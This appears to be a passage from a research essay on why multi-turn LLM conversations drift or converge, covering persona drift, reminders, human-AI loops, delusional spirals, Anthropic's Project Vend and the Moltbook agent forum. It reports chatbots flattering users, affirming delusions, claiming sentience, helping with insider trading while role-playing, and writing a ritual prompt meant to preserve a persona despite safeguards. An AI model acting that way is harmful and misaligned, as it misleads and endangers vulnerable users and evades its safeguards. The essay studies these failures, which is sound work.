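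These figures could arise without any special influence from the latest message, because each conversation keeps to one subject. Suppose coding responses average 1 on the axis and philosophy responses average 0, with a random spread of 0.4 around each average. An embedding that reveals only the subject would then account for 61% of the variation in position but none of the movement between responses, since the subject stays the same within a conversation.

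One of their case studies gives more direct evidence, though it covers a single conversation. The user first told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model went along with several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. While Qwen answered them, its activations moved back to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. The ordinary questions gave the model a familiar task but almost no information about the world.

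### Repeating the goal

A reminder contains even less new information, because it restates a goal already in the transcript. In the customer-service simulations by Dongre and colleagues, two reminders slightly reduced the models' distance from GPT-4.1. The reminders also raised another model's ratings of how well the responses fitted the goal, from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale.

The same researchers asked models to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points over several turns. At each turn, a new message contained a conflicting request, such as for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. In one example with a 130-word limit, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 words on the second turn and 160 on the third. After a reminder, it wrote 125.

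In this task, the incoming messages caused the drift, and a reminder that contained no new information corrected it. That is hard to explain if drift comes only from a lack of input. But the reminders did not always help. The researchers estimated that Llama-3.1-70B's distance settled at 15.7 with reminders, up from 14.8 without them. The distance also measures departure from a goal rather than loss of variety, so a model that wrote three formal bullet points about photosynthesis every time, as instructed, would have converged without drifting.

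### Adding people to the loop

Replacing one model with a person would be a more direct test. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) analyses conversations between people, between models, and between a person and a model. The comparison is of little use here because one author took part in all 58 human–model conversations, during ordinary work, while the eight model–model runs all repeat one task for 25 turns.

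The study's main score measures how much one speaker's message reduces the uncertainty about the other's reply. In 20 of the 24 human–model conversations where both directions could be measured, the person influenced the model's next message more than the model influenced the person's. Only one person took part, so this may just reflect that person's habits. The score also doesn't measure variety. If someone asks two questions in random order and always gets the same answer to each, the questions receive the highest possible score.

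*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) comes closer, with an experiment comparing networks of people, networks of models and mixed networks that produced stories over repeated rounds. Stories from the model-only networks were the most diverse at first, but their diversity score then fell by 0.034. The mixed networks' score started lower, rose by 0.098 and ended highest.

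The missing-input explanation predicts this pattern, but the people-only networks had the lowest average diversity, at 0.823 compared with 0.880 for model-only networks and 0.860 for mixed networks. People therefore did not simply supply variety that the models lacked. The combination may have worked because people and models have different habits, as two different models might. The score compares stories across a network, so it does not show whether a person would keep a single conversation from narrowing.

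*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Fundal and Bizzoni of 87 stories co-written by humans and language models. Fundal and Bizzoni found that human turns introduced more new meaning, while the models mostly elaborated on it.

A useful contribution can also outlast its contributor, even when that contributor is an AI. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of people. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only one in 600 people had discovered alone. The strategy survived through four later all-human generations because people had a reason to pass on what they had learned, whereas the effect of a single push in the restoring-force equation fades.

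### Spirals with a person present

Some conversations become extreme even though a person writes every other message. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person. A model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched one another.

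More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Messages about romance or the chatbot's sentience were much more common in longer conversations, though these subjects may have prolonged the conversations rather than resulted from their length. The study includes only people who had come to harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often long chats go this way. Still, its results show that a steady supply of human messages doesn't guarantee a stable conversation.

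A defender of the missing-input explanation can reply that a person who mostly echoes the model adds little. One user in the study fits this description. The user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several new conversations, revising it between uses. The chatbot then claimed the message had caused "emergent behavior" and credited the user with building a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Much of the text that entered each new conversation had come from the chatbot, but without the user it would have been lost when the old conversation ended.

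A person who echoes the model can also steer a conversation while adding almost no information. Someone who picks one of eight ideas in a reply and asks for more supplies only three bits, but the other seven ideas may never return. If *a* is 0.8 in the restoring-force equation and each of the person's replies increases the displacement by another 30% of its current size, *a* rises to 1.1. A displacement then grows to 2.6 times its original size over ten turns instead of shrinking. An agreeable person could therefore make a conversation more extreme than it would become in a closed loop.

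The reply works less well for another user in the study, who discussed the drug DMT, mistaken psychiatric diagnoses, and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics. This user then tried to found a church and wrote as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. The user introduced a lot of new material, and much of the echoing may have been the chatbot affirming it. It is also unclear whether such a conversation converged. The beliefs expressed became more extreme, but the subjects may have stayed varied, and Moore and colleagues measured delusion and flattery rather than variety. Testing the reply would require measuring how much of each user's message repeats earlier text, perhaps with the kind of compression test that Kong and colleagues applied to models.

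A replay by Lu and colleagues shows that the model's own tendencies matter even when the user's messages stay the same. A user kept insisting that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher, and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen eventually replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." The researchers then sent the same messages again while preventing Qwen's activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. This time, Qwen encouraged healthier behaviour instead of supporting the delusion.

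### A shop at night

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes agents that had customers, tools and a goal, and still drifted. The company and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. For the second phase, they gave it a web browser, better records of its stock and customers, and a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a separate chat channel.

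Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had talked all night and moved on to "eternal transcendence". In the published excerpt, Cash declares an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius replies with a list of "ultimate completion metrics", including revenue of $527 and an infinite pipeline of business. The agents were still counting money, but they were using the results to congratulate each other.

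The timing fits the missing-input explanation. During the day, customers asked for products, haggled and tried to trick Claudius. At night, two instances of the same model had only each other to talk to. They could still search the web, but as with Szeider's taskless agents, access to outside text did not determine what they wrote about.

Other things also changed at night, however. There was probably less work, so the agents may have drifted for lack of tasks rather than lack of input. The conversation was also much longer by morning than the evening before. Observing the agents on a quiet afternoon, or on a night kept busy with orders saved from the day, would help separate these causes. Anthropic does not say how many nights ended this way or whether the agents ever drifted during the day, and it naturally chose a memorable excerpt to publish.

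More forceful prompting eventually stopped the nightly rambling. The new prompts did not bring in customers or news, so this counts against the idea that only outside information can prevent such drift. The evidence is limited because the company also moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during this phase, kept changing the set-up, and gives no rates from before or after the new prompts. The agents may also have exchanged fewer messages, or become equally repetitive about sales.

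### Human prompting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 and admits only AI agents. Within days, agents were discussing their consciousness and promoting a religion called Crustafarianism. People were far more involved than the forum's rules suggested, so Moltbook is weaker evidence of what models write for one another than it first seemed.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use posting times to distinguish the agents' own activity from activity prompted by people. Software typically wakes an agent every four hours or more to check the forum, while a person can tell it to post at any time. Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 54.8% as human-influenced because their posting was irregular and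 15.3% as autonomous because it was regular.

None of the six famous Moltbook themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. A security failure closed the forum for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents. The share of posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% before the shutdown to 4.0% afterwards. Li takes this as evidence that people had been keeping the subject going. If so, the consciousness talk was partly a product of human input rather than something agents turned to on their own.

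The share of posts about consciousness clearly fell, but it is uncertain why. Li had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted against which to check the classification, and gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. An unreliable computer can also cause irregular posting. Promotional posts also rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total. Even if none of those mentioned consciousness, the increase alone would have reduced the consciousness share only to about 9.2%, so most of the fall needs another explanation, possibly that the early excitement wore off.

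Public accounts of the forum were also selective. Li recounts that a researcher found that several widely shared screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Moltbook had few of the long exchanges that spiral in the laboratory, because 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment.

In February 2026, the researchers who had GPT-5.2 talk about climbing built a small simulation of Moltbook, using the forum's main prompts and some of its data. In long threads, Claude tended to discuss consciousness after turn 20. This suggests that the theme can appear when no one is prompting the agent. But consciousness was already among the most upvoted subjects on the real forum, so the data may have led Claude toward it. They report no counts and no version of the simulation in which people kept posting.

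Even an agent that nobody prompts receives text written by people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Moltbook's instructions also suggested starting a discussion about the life of an AI agent. Like a system prompt, this input persists but changes little, so it can determine what an agent writes about without making its posts more varied.

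### What owners supply

Lai and colleagues followed Moltbook for nearly five months and measured variety directly. For 30,076 agents that posted regularly, they computed the average distance between each agent's posts in the same week. Among agents followed for eight weeks, this distance averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users. During an agent's first four weeks, the distance fell by about 0.013 a week. Agents also became slightly more like one another.

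A forum-wide change doesn't explain the decline within agents, because older agents were also less varied than newer ones in the same week. Reddit users showed no such decline. Among agents with at least four weeks of data, 65% became less varied, but the decline was statistically significant for only 13%.

These agents read new posts every day, and many of their owners kept adjusting them, so they were not in closed loops. Their narrowing therefore counts against the claim that closure is necessary for convergence. A defender of the claim can point out that most of what they read came from other agents, which were also becoming more alike. That defence assumes that input must be different as well as new to prevent convergence.

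Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 suggest that the content of human input matters more than its frequency. Owners of agents with above-median variety were about as likely to make changes every week as other owners (69% and 61%). But in their most recent change, 13 of 33 owners of the more varied agents had adjusted the model's settings, tools or information sources, compared with one of 17 owners of the less varied agents. The latter had more often changed the agent's memory or stored context.

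One owner discussed books and personal experiences with his agent at length, which he described as giving it "a library card". Another broadened his agent's subject from affordable food to finance when it began to repeat itself. A third recommended material that was not about AI, to avoid "agents writing about agents for agents writing about agents". Even an agent that worked only on investment analysis ranked above almost 99% of agents for the variety of its posts, which drew on current events, history and philosophy.

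The survey can't show that outside information caused the difference, because its most relevant answer option combines information sources with model settings and tools, and a better model could produce the same result. The difference for that option would also no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for the six options offered to owners. For memory, cause and effect may be reversed, since an owner might adjust it because an agent has started repeating itself. Moltbook also doesn't record whether owners wrote or edited posts, so some of the variety may come from people.

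Novel agents may help others stay varied too. When the share of such agents in a community rose from 2.5% to 6%, the other agents' posts were about 1.2% more diverse. The effect is small and barely distinguishable from zero. A lively week of news could also explain it by making both groups more varied.
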